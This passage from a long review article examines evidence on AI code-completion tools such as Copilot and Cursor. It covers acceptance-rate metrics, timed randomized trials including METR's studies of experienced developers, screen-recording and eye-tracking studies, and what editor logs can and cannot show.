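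The trigger's effect was smaller, partly because both groups in its test already had the filter. The trigger blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. The researchers think this is because programmers work differently when they see different completions, which creates more occasions for a request. Any test on old logs, including Mozannar and colleagues', can't account for such changes, because the logs don't record how programmers would have reacted to the filter.

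Microsoft tested a much simpler rule that stops Copilot from repeating an inline suggestion the programmer has ignored. Without the rule, when a programmer ignored ghost text and moved the cursor, the editor sometimes showed the same suggestion again as a next-edit suggestion. The programmer was presumably unlikely to want it, but had to look at it again. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports a randomized test in which blocking these repeats cut dismissals by 22.4%. Accepted suggestions fell by 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant, although the margin of error allows for a fall of about 7%. New suggestions also took 4% longer to appear.

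### Why acceptance is a poor target

None of these tests measured how long programmers took to finish their work. They relied mainly on acceptance, which is only one of the four quantities in the formula. A tool can raise the acceptance rate by offering less code at a time, since the first line of a function is more likely to be right than the whole function.

Mozannar and colleagues showed that ranking suggestions by predicted acceptance can favor fragments over complete solutions. They trained a model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, then used it to score correct solutions to 164 short Python exercises, cutting each solution off at every possible point. Ideally, the full solution would score highest. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 exercises.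 For at least 40 exercises, it was a single token.

Very short suggestions can also take more time than they save. Endings for half-typed words, such as `agonal()` for someone typing `diagonal()`, were among the suggestions the model predicted programmers were most likely to reject. The researchers suspect that the distraction outweighs the few keystrokes saved, because the programmer already knows what comes next.

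While merging Copilot's models, Microsoft's engineers suspected that programmers were accepting suggestions that started well, then rewriting or deleting them because they were incomplete. They added longer examples to the training data and a grader that failed incomplete code, such as a function signature without the body that the reference answer included. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters on one of their benchmarks. But in randomized tests of several later versions, programmers kept significantly fewer characters of suggested code after five minutes than with the models then in use.

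## Timed experiments on set tasks

Timed experiments estimate how much time the tool saves. Researchers give programmers a task, usually choose at random who works with the tool, and compare the times. Acceptance rates can't show time saved, because they don't include a comparison with work done without the tool.

A trial shows what whole-function autocomplete adds to name completion only if the comparison group's editor has name completion. If that group works without any completion, the measured gain also includes whatever name completion would have contributed.

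### What name completion contributes

Name completion helps programmers, though apparently not by saving much typing. *Usability Analysis of Programming Assistants*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, describes an experiment in which 32 programmers worked with an unfamiliar API, some with name completion and some without, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Those with completion spent significantly less time reading documentation and scored significantly higher on a later test of how well they knew the API. (A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.) They didn't press significantly fewer keys, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest saving.

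The list of names seems to have worked as a short reference manual. A trial that took name completion away from its comparison group would therefore make those programmers look more things up, and the time they spent doing so would inflate the measured time savings from the language model.

### Copilot against IntelliSense

Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) compared the two kinds of completion directly in an early trial, reported in *Expectation vs. Experience*. They asked 24 people to do one Python task with Copilot, which offered only completion, and a different one with IntelliSense, the name completion in Visual Studio Code. All but one were students, and most had at least two years of programming experience. The tasks were to delete two columns from a data file (easy), collect every link on a web page (medium) and plot sales figures in a set format (hard). Participants had 20 minutes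 per task and could search the web with either tool.

| | IntelliSense | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the easy task | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Finished the medium task | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Finished the hard task | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Average time of those who finished | 10 min 23 s | 9 min 18 s |

Copilot users who finished were about a minute faster, but the *p*-value was 0.53, meaning that if the tools were equally fast, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The difference in failures, five against two, wasn't significant either.

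The averages also overstate Copilot's speed because they leave out everyone who ran out of time. If each failure counts as 20 minutes, both tools average between 11 and 12 minutes.

In three of the five Copilot failures, the participant started with faulty code from Copilot and tried to repair it. Copilot gave one participant a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text, to find the links in the web page. Regular expressions are very hard to get right for web pages, and a library that reads the page's structure would have been a better choice. The participant kept trying to fix the pattern until time ran out. In the break-even formula, this suggestion has a very large correction cost *c*.

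Copilot wrote nearly the whole task for four other participants, who changed little or nothing. On the easy task, one Copilot user took over 20 minutes, while the other seven averaged 4 minutes 11 seconds. The IntelliSense group averaged 5 minutes 45 seconds, excluding its slowest member.

Despite their task times, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot to IntelliSense, and 23 found it more helpful. Many valued having a starting point even when the code was wrong. But only 10 felt more confident about Copilot's code than about IntelliSense's suggestions.

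This trial is too small to show that Copilot makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the *p*-value, is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. It runs from roughly four and a half minutes faster to two and a half minutes slower, which includes a time saving of more than 40%.

### A web server in less than half the time

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) found an even larger saving. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and randomly assigned 45 to a group with Copilot and 50 to a group without it. Everyone had to write a basic web server in JavaScript as fast as possible, and their pay depended on their time. A submission counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, which the participants could read but not change.

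The comparison group could use anything except Copilot, including web search and whatever name completion their editors had. Copilot was then only a completion tool, so this trial, like the one above, measures what model completion adds to name completion.

The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0017), but its size is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The share who finished was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

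The headline "55.8% faster" can mislead. The researchers measured time, and someone who needs 55.8% less time works more than twice as fast.

### Why the two results are so far apart

The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because their confidence intervals overlap. Neither result would be very surprising if Copilot had saved 30% in both trials. The designs also differ in ways that could produce a gap.

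One explanation is the choice of task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) objects that a basic web server is unlike most development work and probably resembles a lot of the code that language models learned from. This can't be the whole explanation, since deleting columns and plotting a graph are common exercises too. A server that takes over two hours to write by hand also leaves much more time to save than a ten-minute script, and on a short task a single bad suggestion can cancel out all the time Copilot saves.

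The visible tests probably helped as well, because programmers could run them to find out whether a suggestion they had accepted was faulty. Few real tasks come with a complete set of tests already written. The tests checked only whether the server worked, and the researchers didn't examine code quality in other ways.

The averages leave out the 10 people with Copilot and the 15 without it who didn't finish. Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but the people who finish may no longer be comparable. Since pay depended on speed, anyone who was doing badly had a reason to give up.

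Two cases with invented numbers, which the trial's data can't distinguish, show how much this could matter. If the ten missing Copilot users would have needed 300 minutes each and the missing people in the other group were average, the saving would fall from 56% to 24%. If instead the 15 missing people without Copilot would have needed 300 minutes each and the missing Copilot users were average, the saving would rise to 65%.

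Four people took more than 300 minutes, all of them without Copilot, which also raised that group's average. Leaving them out would lower the average to 143 minutes at most and the time saving to 50% or less. Peng and colleagues report that their result still holds without these four, so the four explain only part of the gap.

Afterwards, participants who had used Copilot guessed, on average, that it had raised their productivity by 35%, which the researchers read as an underestimate. But the comparison group, who had seen only a one-minute video of Copilot, also guessed 35% on average. The guesses may therefore reflect what programmers expected of the tool more than what they noticed while using it.

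### A harder task at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues looked for a task closer to daily work at Google than the web-server task. The 96 participants, all full-time Google engineers, received ten files with 474 lines of C++ code and had to add a service that records messages from a fictional product. They had to find their way around unfamiliar code, follow Google's internal standards, and update the tests and build files.

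The trial randomly gave half of the participants three AI features, while the other half switched these features off. One feature used a model to complete single or multiple lines, another, Smart Paste, adjusted pasted code to fit its new surroundings, and the third changed code in response to a written request. The trial therefore tested completion only in combination with the other two features. Ordinary name completion wasn't one of the three, so it presumably stayed on.

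Engineers with the AI features took 96 minutes on average, against 114 without. Dropout was low, with 93 of the 96 engineers finishing. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.038) in a simple comparison of times on a logarithmic scale, which gives very slow people less weight. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI tools, the researchers estimated that the features saved about 21% of the time. The interval around that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it just includes zero.

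Paradis and colleagues think their result differs from the web-server trial's mainly because of the participants, since Upwork's freelancers probably vary more in skill than Google's engineers. The difference in tasks is another plausible reason. A model trained on code for thousands of web servers is well prepared to write another, while a Google logging service depends on internal conventions and on code in several files.

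The two trials also differ on who gains most. Less experienced freelancers seemed to gain more (*p* = 0.06), while at Google, senior engineers seemed to gain more, though that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.71). Neither trial had enough people to establish how experience affects the gain.

### Completion against chat

Since 2023 many programmers have had a chat window beside their code as well as completion inside it. They describe what they want in the chat and copy or insert the answer. *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models* (Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2024) compared chat and completion in a study of 24 people, mostly students and recent graduates. Each did three Python tasks, one with Copilot's completions, one with a GPT-3 chat panel inside the editor, and one with neither. Participants had about 15 minutes per task and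 could search the web throughout.

Participants met about 65% more of the task's requirements per minute with AI completion or chat than without an AI tool. The researchers found no significant difference between the two tools, or in code quality.

Participants used the tools differently, though. They accepted an average of 12.6 pieces of code per task from completion, each about 43 characters long, compared with five pieces averaging 205 characters from chat. Most people stopped taking code from the web once they had either tool, so part of the gain probably came from less searching.

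The comparison group in this study may not have had proper name completion, because it used Visual Studio Code without extensions. The editor needs an extension to analyze Python, and without one it suggests words from open files. Some of the 65% may therefore come from help with looking things up that name completion would normally give. A few very fast participants also raised the average. One finished the completion task in under four minutes by pasting in the task description and didn't check the result thoroughly.

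The 65% reported by Weber and colleagues is an increase in requirements met per minute, whereas the 56% from the web-server trial is a reduction in time, so the two figures are not directly comparable, although Weber and colleagues say they match. Meeting 65% more requirements per minute means spending about 39% less time on each. Expressed as a rate, the web-server result would be an increase of about 126%.

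*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, used models of varying strength, so it can show how much the model matters. In it, 243 people, most of them computer science students, solved as many Python tasks as they could in 35 minutes. One group had no language model, and the others had either completion or chat. Everyone used the same editor in a web browser, so any name completion it offered was the same for all. Nobody could search the web, so the group without a model had less help than a programmer at work would.

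The researchers had planned for 50 people per group but ended up with about 30, so for their main results they combined completion and chat users of the same type of model:

| Model | Form | Change from the 400-second average without a model | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Completion or chat | −78 s (20% less) | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion weights | Completion or chat | −64 s (16% less) | 0.12 |
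| GPT-4o | Chat only | −60 s (15% less) | 0.10 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion weights | Completion or chat | +10 s (3% more) | Not reported |

The smallest model saved no time, which suggests that a weak model's suggestions can take up as much time as they save. But a better model didn't always help much more. GPT-3.5 beat the larger CodeLlama model by 85% on a standard set of programming exercises, yet people who chatted with GPT-3.5 were only about 8% faster, and the interval around that estimate includes zero.

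No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. The researchers suggest that 35 minutes was too short for faster work to add up to another finished task. Another possible reason is that participants spent only about 21 of the 35 minutes on tasks they completed (an average of 3.6 tasks at about six minutes each). They presumably spent much of the rest on tasks they skipped or didn't finish, and a tool that speeds up only the tasks people can solve wouldn't reduce that time.

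The effect also depended on the kind of task. Participants with a model took 26% less time to rearrange tables of data and 17% less to extend existing code, but 11% more on algorithm puzzles. The researchers call these differences suggestive, but the pattern fits the idea that completion helps most when the programmer knows what the result should look like but would otherwise have to look up the right library functions.

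Participants rated chat as significantly more helpful than completion, although they performed similarly with both. With GPT-3.5, the ratings were 6.3 out of 10 for chat and 5.1 for completion. Acceptance rates were again a poor guide to time saved. Participants accepted only 5% of the larger CodeLlama model's completions and 9% of the smaller one's, although of the two, only the larger seemed to save time.

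The completion tool in this study was cruder than a commercial one. It waited two seconds before making a suggestion, and it cut suggestions off at a random length, which often left a function unfinished. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues therefore warn that they may have underestimated the gains from commercial tools.

### Using both at once

Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, observed 22 employees of the software company SAP working on tasks of about six minutes each. The tasks covered coding, debugging, documentation and testing in Java, as well as summaries and brainstorming. In the first session, half the participants worked without Copilot. In the second, everyone had it and could use inline suggestions, chat or both, as programmers can in daily work. The editor was otherwise the same, so any name completion it offered was available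 throughout.

Participants who used only inline suggestions (*p* = 0.02) or only chat (*p* = 0.002) finished significantly faster than those without Copilot. In the researchers' statistical model, they took roughly 37% less time with inline suggestions and 36% less with chat. Those who used both on the same task weren't significantly faster. Perceived workload followed a similar pattern. Only chat significantly raised the chance of completing a task.

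Tasks took less time than the average without Copilot when participants used up to 13 inline suggestions or up to six chat prompts, but mostly took longer when participants used more.

Heavy use of Copilot may be a sign of trouble as much as a cause of it, so these numbers do not set limits on how much to use it. The participants decided for themselves how to use it, and a task that is going badly leads to more prompts, more suggestions and a switch from one tool to the other. The researchers note that people mostly switched after unsatisfactory results.

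A comparison of task times with and without Copilot depended less on these choices. It showed no significant difference between the two groups or between the two sessions. With so few people, there could still be a real gain, but this result makes the 37% less convincing.

The participants worked in California, but the study laptop had a German keyboard, on which some keys are in different places. The researchers expect this to have affected every condition equally. But if the keyboard slowed typing, each keystroke avoided by accepting a suggestion saved more time, so the keyboard may have exaggerated the benefit of inline suggestions.

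### Experienced developers on their own projects

In all these trials, people worked on code or tasks that were new to them. Becker and colleagues, at the research nonprofit METR, instead studied developers working on code they knew well. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks for their project, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

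Fixing the tasks in advance avoids a problem with trials that count lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise without more work getting done, because an AI tool can make programmers write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, each taking about two hours. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor based on Visual Studio Code that adds language-model completion, chat and a coding agent. In the comparison condition, they couldn't use completion from a language model but could still use other autocomplete, including name completion.

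Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

Before each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. On average, they predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they thought they had needed about 80 minutes with it, when they had actually needed about 119. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

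The developers were free to ignore the AI, so allowing it could slow them down only if they kept using it when it wasn't helping. Their belief that it was saving time would explain why they did. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the time seem shorter.

Overconfidence alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because programmers in the web-server trial guessed a saving of 35% when the measured saving was 56%. The guesses in the two trials were fairly close, at 35% and 20%, but the measured effects went in opposite directions. Programmers' impressions of their own speed therefore seem to be weak evidence of the effect's size, or even its direction.

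Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown by comparing tasks, interviewing developers and labelling screen recordings. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggested changes, and with AI allowed they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on tasks they already knew how to do. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and much of what a developer needs to know about a project that large isn't written down. One developer explained that an odd-looking line had to stay because of older data, but the model didn't have that information.

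This fits the break-even formula. An expert working on familiar code writes quickly, so a suggestion saves less time. A model without the background knowledge also makes more mistakes that the expert has to correct. The researchers say that developers on new or unfamiliar projects might well benefit.

However, the trial provides little evidence about completion itself, because the developers used Cursor's chat or agent in most of the tasks where AI was allowed. Writing a request, waiting for an answer and checking changes across several files take time that a line of ghost text doesn't. An experienced developer could lose time with an agent and still save a little with completion, and this trial couldn't separate the two effects.

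### Why the follow-up gave no reliable estimate

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and more people. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
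| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both newer estimates suggest a time saving, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of those who expected the most from it refused to join METR's study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

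Trials can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. AI would save 15% of the total time, but a trial that left out those three tasks would measure no saving. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

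Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandoned the tasks that were slowest by hand, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Task times also became hard to define as developers increasingly used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and an hour spent that way isn't equivalent to an hour of full attention to one task. Some participants didn't know how much time to report for each task.

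METR concludes that the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 were likely benefiting more from AI than a year earlier. But it considers its data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase. The second trial is even less informative about completion than the first, because the tools that made developers unwilling to work without AI were largely agents.

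METR is now considering other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to a single condition would stop them from choosing tasks to suit it, but would make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI. METR could also give every developer the same fixed task, which would prevent them from holding tasks back but would again leave it unclear how far the result applies to their ordinary work.

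## Recordings of programmers at work

Task times show whether programmers finish sooner with model completion, but not whether they write code differently. Researchers have studied that using screen recordings, eye trackers and logs of every change to a file. Most of these studies have between 20 and 55 participants and cover an hour or two of work on tasks that the researchers chose. Most also lack a comparison group without the tool, so the best sign of a changed habit is something that people with only name completion have no reason to do, such as writing a comment to get code back.

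### Knowing the next step, or looking for one

*Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) describes two ways of using model completion. The researchers watched 20 people, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes while talking through what they were doing. Copilot had no chat at the time, only ghost text and, on request, a side pane with up to ten alternatives. The researchers started without a hypothesis and tagged every moment that involved Copilot. By the eighth session they had begun to see two patterns, and they designed the later tasks to test them.

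In acceleration, the programmer knows the next step and uses the suggestion to type it. For example, one participant typed `client_conn.se` and immediately accepted `client_conn.send_message()`. In exploration, the programmer uses suggestions to work out what the next step is. Someone who has never drawn a chart in Python might describe it in a comment, open the suggestions pane and compare the alternatives. Participants switched between the two modes within a single task.

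| | Acceleration | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | The programmer has broken the task into small, clear steps | The programmer doesn't know how to start, or the code misbehaves |
| Share of prompts that are comments | 13.1% | 57.2% |
| Welcome length | The rest of a line, or one small unit such as a loop | Often a long block, or several alternatives |
| How the programmer checks | A glance for the expected names and structure | Reading line by line, looking up documentation |
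| If the code is only partly right | Usually rejects it, unless the fix is obvious | Often accepts it and edits it |

Participants disliked long suggestions during acceleration. One looked at a 16-line suggestion for four seconds and said, "Oh God, no. Absolutely not." Others felt they had to read the code and then lost their train of thought. Three of the nine people who had used Copilot before the study had switched it off, partly because of such distractions.

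During exploration, programmers risked accepting code they couldn't repair. Copilot gave one participant code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant didn't find the cause, spent a long time on an unrelated fix and never finished the task.

Acceleration is close to what programmers already do with name completion, which could also have found `send_message` from its first two letters. Exploration differs more from name completion, because a list of names can help someone learn an unfamiliar library but doesn't give them a way to split up a task.

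In total, participants spent 248.6 minutes exploring with Copilot and 104.7 minutes accelerating. This ratio depends heavily on the tasks, and the researchers had deliberately included unfamiliar libraries. One participant who worked out the algorithm for a text puzzle early spent 15.8 minutes accelerating and 3.4 minutes exploring. People who used the programming language professionally also accelerated more.

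The counts can't independently confirm the theory, since they come from the recordings the researchers used to develop it. As a further check, one of the researchers applied the same categories to five livestreams by other programmers and found both modes there too.

Programmers can now explore in a chat window instead. In the study at SAP, however, 14 of 20 developers used inline suggestions more often than chat (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*). Counting uses favors completion, because one chat answer usually contains much more code than one inline suggestion.

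Exploration in this sense means looking for code to write. Programmers may want less help when trying to understand existing code. DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, describes a study at UC Berkeley in which student developers readily used AI assistants for routine code and for installing packages, but largely ignored their suggestions when interpreting complex code. AI assistants include more than completion tools, but the result makes particular sense for completion, which adds code but doesn't explain existing code.

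### Half the session on the tool

In *Reading between the lines*, 21 programmers labelled recordings of their own work, because a recording shows that a programmer has stopped typing but not why. Each first spent about 12 minutes on a set task, usually in Python, using the August 2022 version of Copilot, which only offered completions. The researchers presented the instructions as an image so that nobody could paste them in as a prompt.

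Right afterwards, participants watched the recording in short segments. A new segment began whenever a suggestion appeared or the programmer acted on one. For each segment, they chose one of 12 activities, and they applied 3,137 labels in all. Five of the activities exist only because of the tool:

| Activity | Average share of the session |
|---|---|
| Checking a suggestion | 22.4% |
| Editing an accepted suggestion | About 12%* |
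| Writing a prompt, or accepting code to check later | About 13%* |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% |
| **All five tool-related activities** | **51.5%** |
| Writing new code | 14% |

\* Calculated by subtraction from the study's totals.

The programmers spent the rest of the session thinking about new code, editing their own code, testing and debugging, reading and writing documentation, and pausing for reasons unrelated to the code.

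These programmers spent more time checking suggestions than writing new code, whereas a name from a completion list takes almost no checking. Using Copilot took up half the session, but without it they would have spent some of that time writing the same code or searching the web. The study had no group without Copilot, so it didn't measure how much.

The shares also varied widely. Every participant spent more than 21% of the session on the five activities, and half spent more than 47%. Eleven of the 21 had never used Copilot before and may have checked or waited more than regular users would. However, the labelling rules probably undercount checking, because if a participant checked a suggestion and then typed new code within one segment, the whole segment counted as writing.

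Checking code may be harder when people know that a model wrote it. In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 developers to check and fix code from Copilot, and told only half of them where it came from. According to Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, those who knew the source debugged differently and had a higher mental workload. The experiment studied the repair of code that Copilot had already written, not the use of completion while typing.

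### What programmers look at

People can't label glances that are too brief to remember, so Alakmeh and colleagues tracked the eyes of 35 participants, a mix of professionals and students, and logged the suggestions and edits. Matching gaze to suggestions is difficult because ghost text moves when the file scrolls and often disappears without being inserted. *PosEyeDOM* (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, 2026) describes a logger for such studies. It runs with a web-based version of Visual Studio Code and records each inline suggestion's content, screen position and time of appearance, so that researchers can match it to the eye tracker's data.

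Participants never looked at about half of the suggestions. They glanced at the rest for about 0.9 seconds each and used at most a quarter of those, or at most 12 or 13 of every 100 suggestions overall.

Programmers presumably lost little time to the unread half. But an eye tracker records where the eyes point, and a programmer can notice a block of grey text appearing without looking straight at it.

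Alakmeh and colleagues conclude that each suggestion causes a "micro-interruption" that disrupts the developer's flow. In the *Grounded Copilot* recordings, how much a suggestion disrupted the programmer seemed to depend on the suggestion. Participants accepted short, expected endings to a line without losing their place, and complained mostly about long blocks that arrived when they already knew what to write.

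Without an eye tracker, researchers have to rely on how long a suggestion stays on the screen, which is a poor measure of reading. In *Reading between the lines*, programmers took an average of 6.1 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 12.2 seconds before students took any action. The participants and tasks differed, but these times are so much longer than 0.9 seconds that programmers were probably thinking about something else for most of that time. While participants in *Reading between the lines* were writing new code, they accepted only 7% of the suggestions on the screen.

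### Writing for the model

The clearest change in habit is that programmers write some text only for the model. In *Grounded Copilot*, 15 of the 20 participants wrote at least one comment as a prompt. Several said they normally add comments after finishing the code. With Copilot, they wrote the comment first and reworded it or added detail if the suggestion was wrong.

Many participants then deleted the comments they had written for Copilot. One had written a comment about converting text to an array and said keeping it would be pointless, because anyone could see what the code did. Another said that comments for Copilot weren't the kind used to document code. Finished files may therefore contain few of these comments.

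Participants in *Reading between the lines* steered Copilot by writing a one-line comment, writing a docstring, or typing the start of a function, such as `def add_time`, and pausing. One participant wanted the position of the largest value in a table of correlations and asked for "the indices of the max value", but Copilot's code returned the value itself. The participant changed the comment to ask for the two most correlated features and accepted the next suggestion, which looked up a position.

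The researchers counted 59 such attempts, and 81.3% of them ended with an accepted suggestion, though the participant may have had to fix the code afterwards. Copilot also interrupted participants with 234 suggestions while they were still writing prompts, and they accepted only 10.7% of these.

Participants sometimes paused deliberately to get a suggestion. When none of the standard labels fitted, two participants described their activity as typing a few letters and expecting a suggestion. After writing a prompt, participants went straight to waiting about a quarter of the time. Waiting for suggestions is a new reason to stop typing, though it took up little of the session overall.

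One of the livestreamers in *Grounded Copilot* wrote unusually descriptive function names instead of comments. These names could make the program easier to read because they stay in the code, unlike a comment that is later deleted.

Several participants in *Grounded Copilot* commented out code that Copilot had suggested, hoping to get a different suggestion. They wrongly assumed that Copilot would ignore the commented-out code, even though they were also using comments as prompts.

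*Cracking CodeWhisperer* (Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues, 2025) found similar habits among students using a different tool, Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which completed code and comments in the editor. The researchers recorded the screens of one group of ten students and used a plugin to log the edits of a second group of ten. Students gave the tool commands that began with words such as "Create" or "Write", but used a different style in the comments they kept to explain their code.

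More often, the students steered the tool just by starting a line. On the easiest tasks, they accepted suggestions that finished a partly written line about three times as often as suggestions that started from an empty line. On the hardest tasks, they did so seven times as often. Much of their use therefore began more like name completion than like a request for a whole function.

### Accepting first and editing later

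Programmers sometimes press Tab to accept a suggestion before they have checked it. In *Reading between the lines*, participants labelled 61 segments as accepting a suggestion with a plan to check it later. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's normal colors, which are easier to read than grey. Others were getting a class one line at a time and couldn't judge a line that called `cost()` until Copilot had suggested the `cost` function. These suggestions were about as long as those that people checked first, so length wasn't the reason for waiting.

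Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted in this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Counting the checks made after acceptance raises the average checking time for the first group from about 3 seconds to 15, and the median from 2 seconds to 6.5. The 0.9-second glances in the eye-tracking study may therefore leave out much of the time programmers spend reading the suggestions they accept.

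Some participants in *Grounded Copilot* accepted code they knew was wrong so that they could edit it. One took a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. Another accepted 15 lines for handling messages, then deleted the contents of every branch and kept only the outline. Name completion can't be used this way, because a single name has no structure to reuse.

Students also accepted suggested comments and then rewrote them. One of Javahar and colleagues' participants accepted a comment about printing a favorite color, deleted everything after "Write a program tha", and finished the sentence with a request to rename files. A log would record this as an accepted suggestion, even though the student kept only the generic opening words.

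Javahar and colleagues also measured retention, by checking which of the tool's inserted lines were still in the submitted files:

| | Basic Python | Handling files | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code lines kept | 39% | 58% | 65% |
| Comment lines kept | 38% | 58% | 88% |

The researchers suggest that students came to trust the tool more as they got used to it. But the tasks also got harder during the session, so students may have kept more code because they were less able to write it themselves. The plugin could also only infer which insertions came from CodeWhisperer, some students have no recorded activity, and one has identical counts on all 11 measures for the second and third sets of tasks, which looks like a copying error.

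Hutchison and colleagues counted edits more directly, in a study of completion alone. They gave 55 students in a first-year Java course a tool that suggested one line at a time, and logged what happened to each suggestion during a one-hour task:

| What the student did | Average per student |
|---|---|
| Ignored the suggestion | 36.3 |
| Accepted with Tab and left it alone at first | 17.1 |
| Accepted with Tab and edited it immediately | 17.7 |
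| Accepted with Tab and deleted it immediately | 0.6 |
| Typed the suggestion out by hand | 1.3 |

Students immediately edited or deleted about half of the lines they accepted with Tab. They varied widely, and ten never accepted a line with Tab and left it alone. Some of the edits may have been responses to wrong suggestions that the researchers planted to test attention, but students who left more Tab-accepted lines unedited also let more of the planted errors through.

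Over half of the students typed out at least one suggestion character by character (bottom row). Most tools would log that as a rejection, even though the student used the code.

### What users expect from suggestions

Desolda and colleagues asked what people want from model completion, without watching them use it. They held eight discussions, each with seven computer science students, about a fictional developer whose editor suggests code. Of the 56 students, 27 had used such tools, 22 only knew about them, and 7 had never heard of them. A group could support more than one answer:

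| Expectation | Groups out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Suggestions appear only on request | 5 |
| They appear unasked | 4 |
| They appear unasked when the need is obvious, otherwise on request | 6 |
| The code appears in a separate area | 7 |
| It appears inline, in a distinct style | 5 |
| The programmer can control how much code a suggestion contains | 7 |
| Suggestions start small, with more detail on request | 4 |

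Some groups wanted short suggestions inline and longer ones in a separate window. This matches the two modes in *Grounded Copilot*, where people wanted short completions when they knew the next step and alternatives when they didn't. Most completion tools show the same grey text in both modes.

However, people may ask for things in a discussion that don't suit them in practice. Five participants in *Grounded Copilot* disliked the separate pane after using it. One said code was much easier to judge in the place where it would go, and another spent a long time trying to tell the alternatives apart.

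## Logs from editors in daily use

Unlike the recordings, editors' logs cover thousands of programmers doing their own work for months. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) notes that IntelliCode's top five suggestions included the right function call 90% of the time in tests on existing code, but only 70% of the time in real use.

### What a log records

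Logs record what programmers do but not why they do it. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, Copilot's logs recorded every suggestion that appeared and every one the programmer accepted, along with its length. They also recorded whether the accepted code was still there after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. Code counted as mostly unchanged if later edits came to less than a third of its length.

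Companies usually turn these events into three measures:

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions divided by displayed ones. Google and Meta generally ignore suggestions that disappear within 750 milliseconds | How long the suggestions are, and how much time people spend reading them |
| Share of characters written by the tool | Accepted characters divided by all new characters, with or without pasted text | Whether the programmer later deletes the code |
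| Retention | Accepted code still present after a set time, divided by all accepted code | Whether the code is right, since an unnoticed mistake also stays |

Even a rejection is hard to interpret, because a log can't show whether the programmer read the suggestion. In a 2026 test of Copilot, users of the older models dismissed only 2.4% of ghost-text suggestions, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. Programmers normally leave most suggestions unaccepted, so the other unaccepted ones presumably disappeared because people kept typing.

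A high acceptance rate can even go with lost time. Suppose a programmer types four characters a second and spends 0.9 seconds on each suggestion, the average glance in the eye-tracking study. One tool only finishes words. Another suggests whole lines, each of which needs four seconds of correction:

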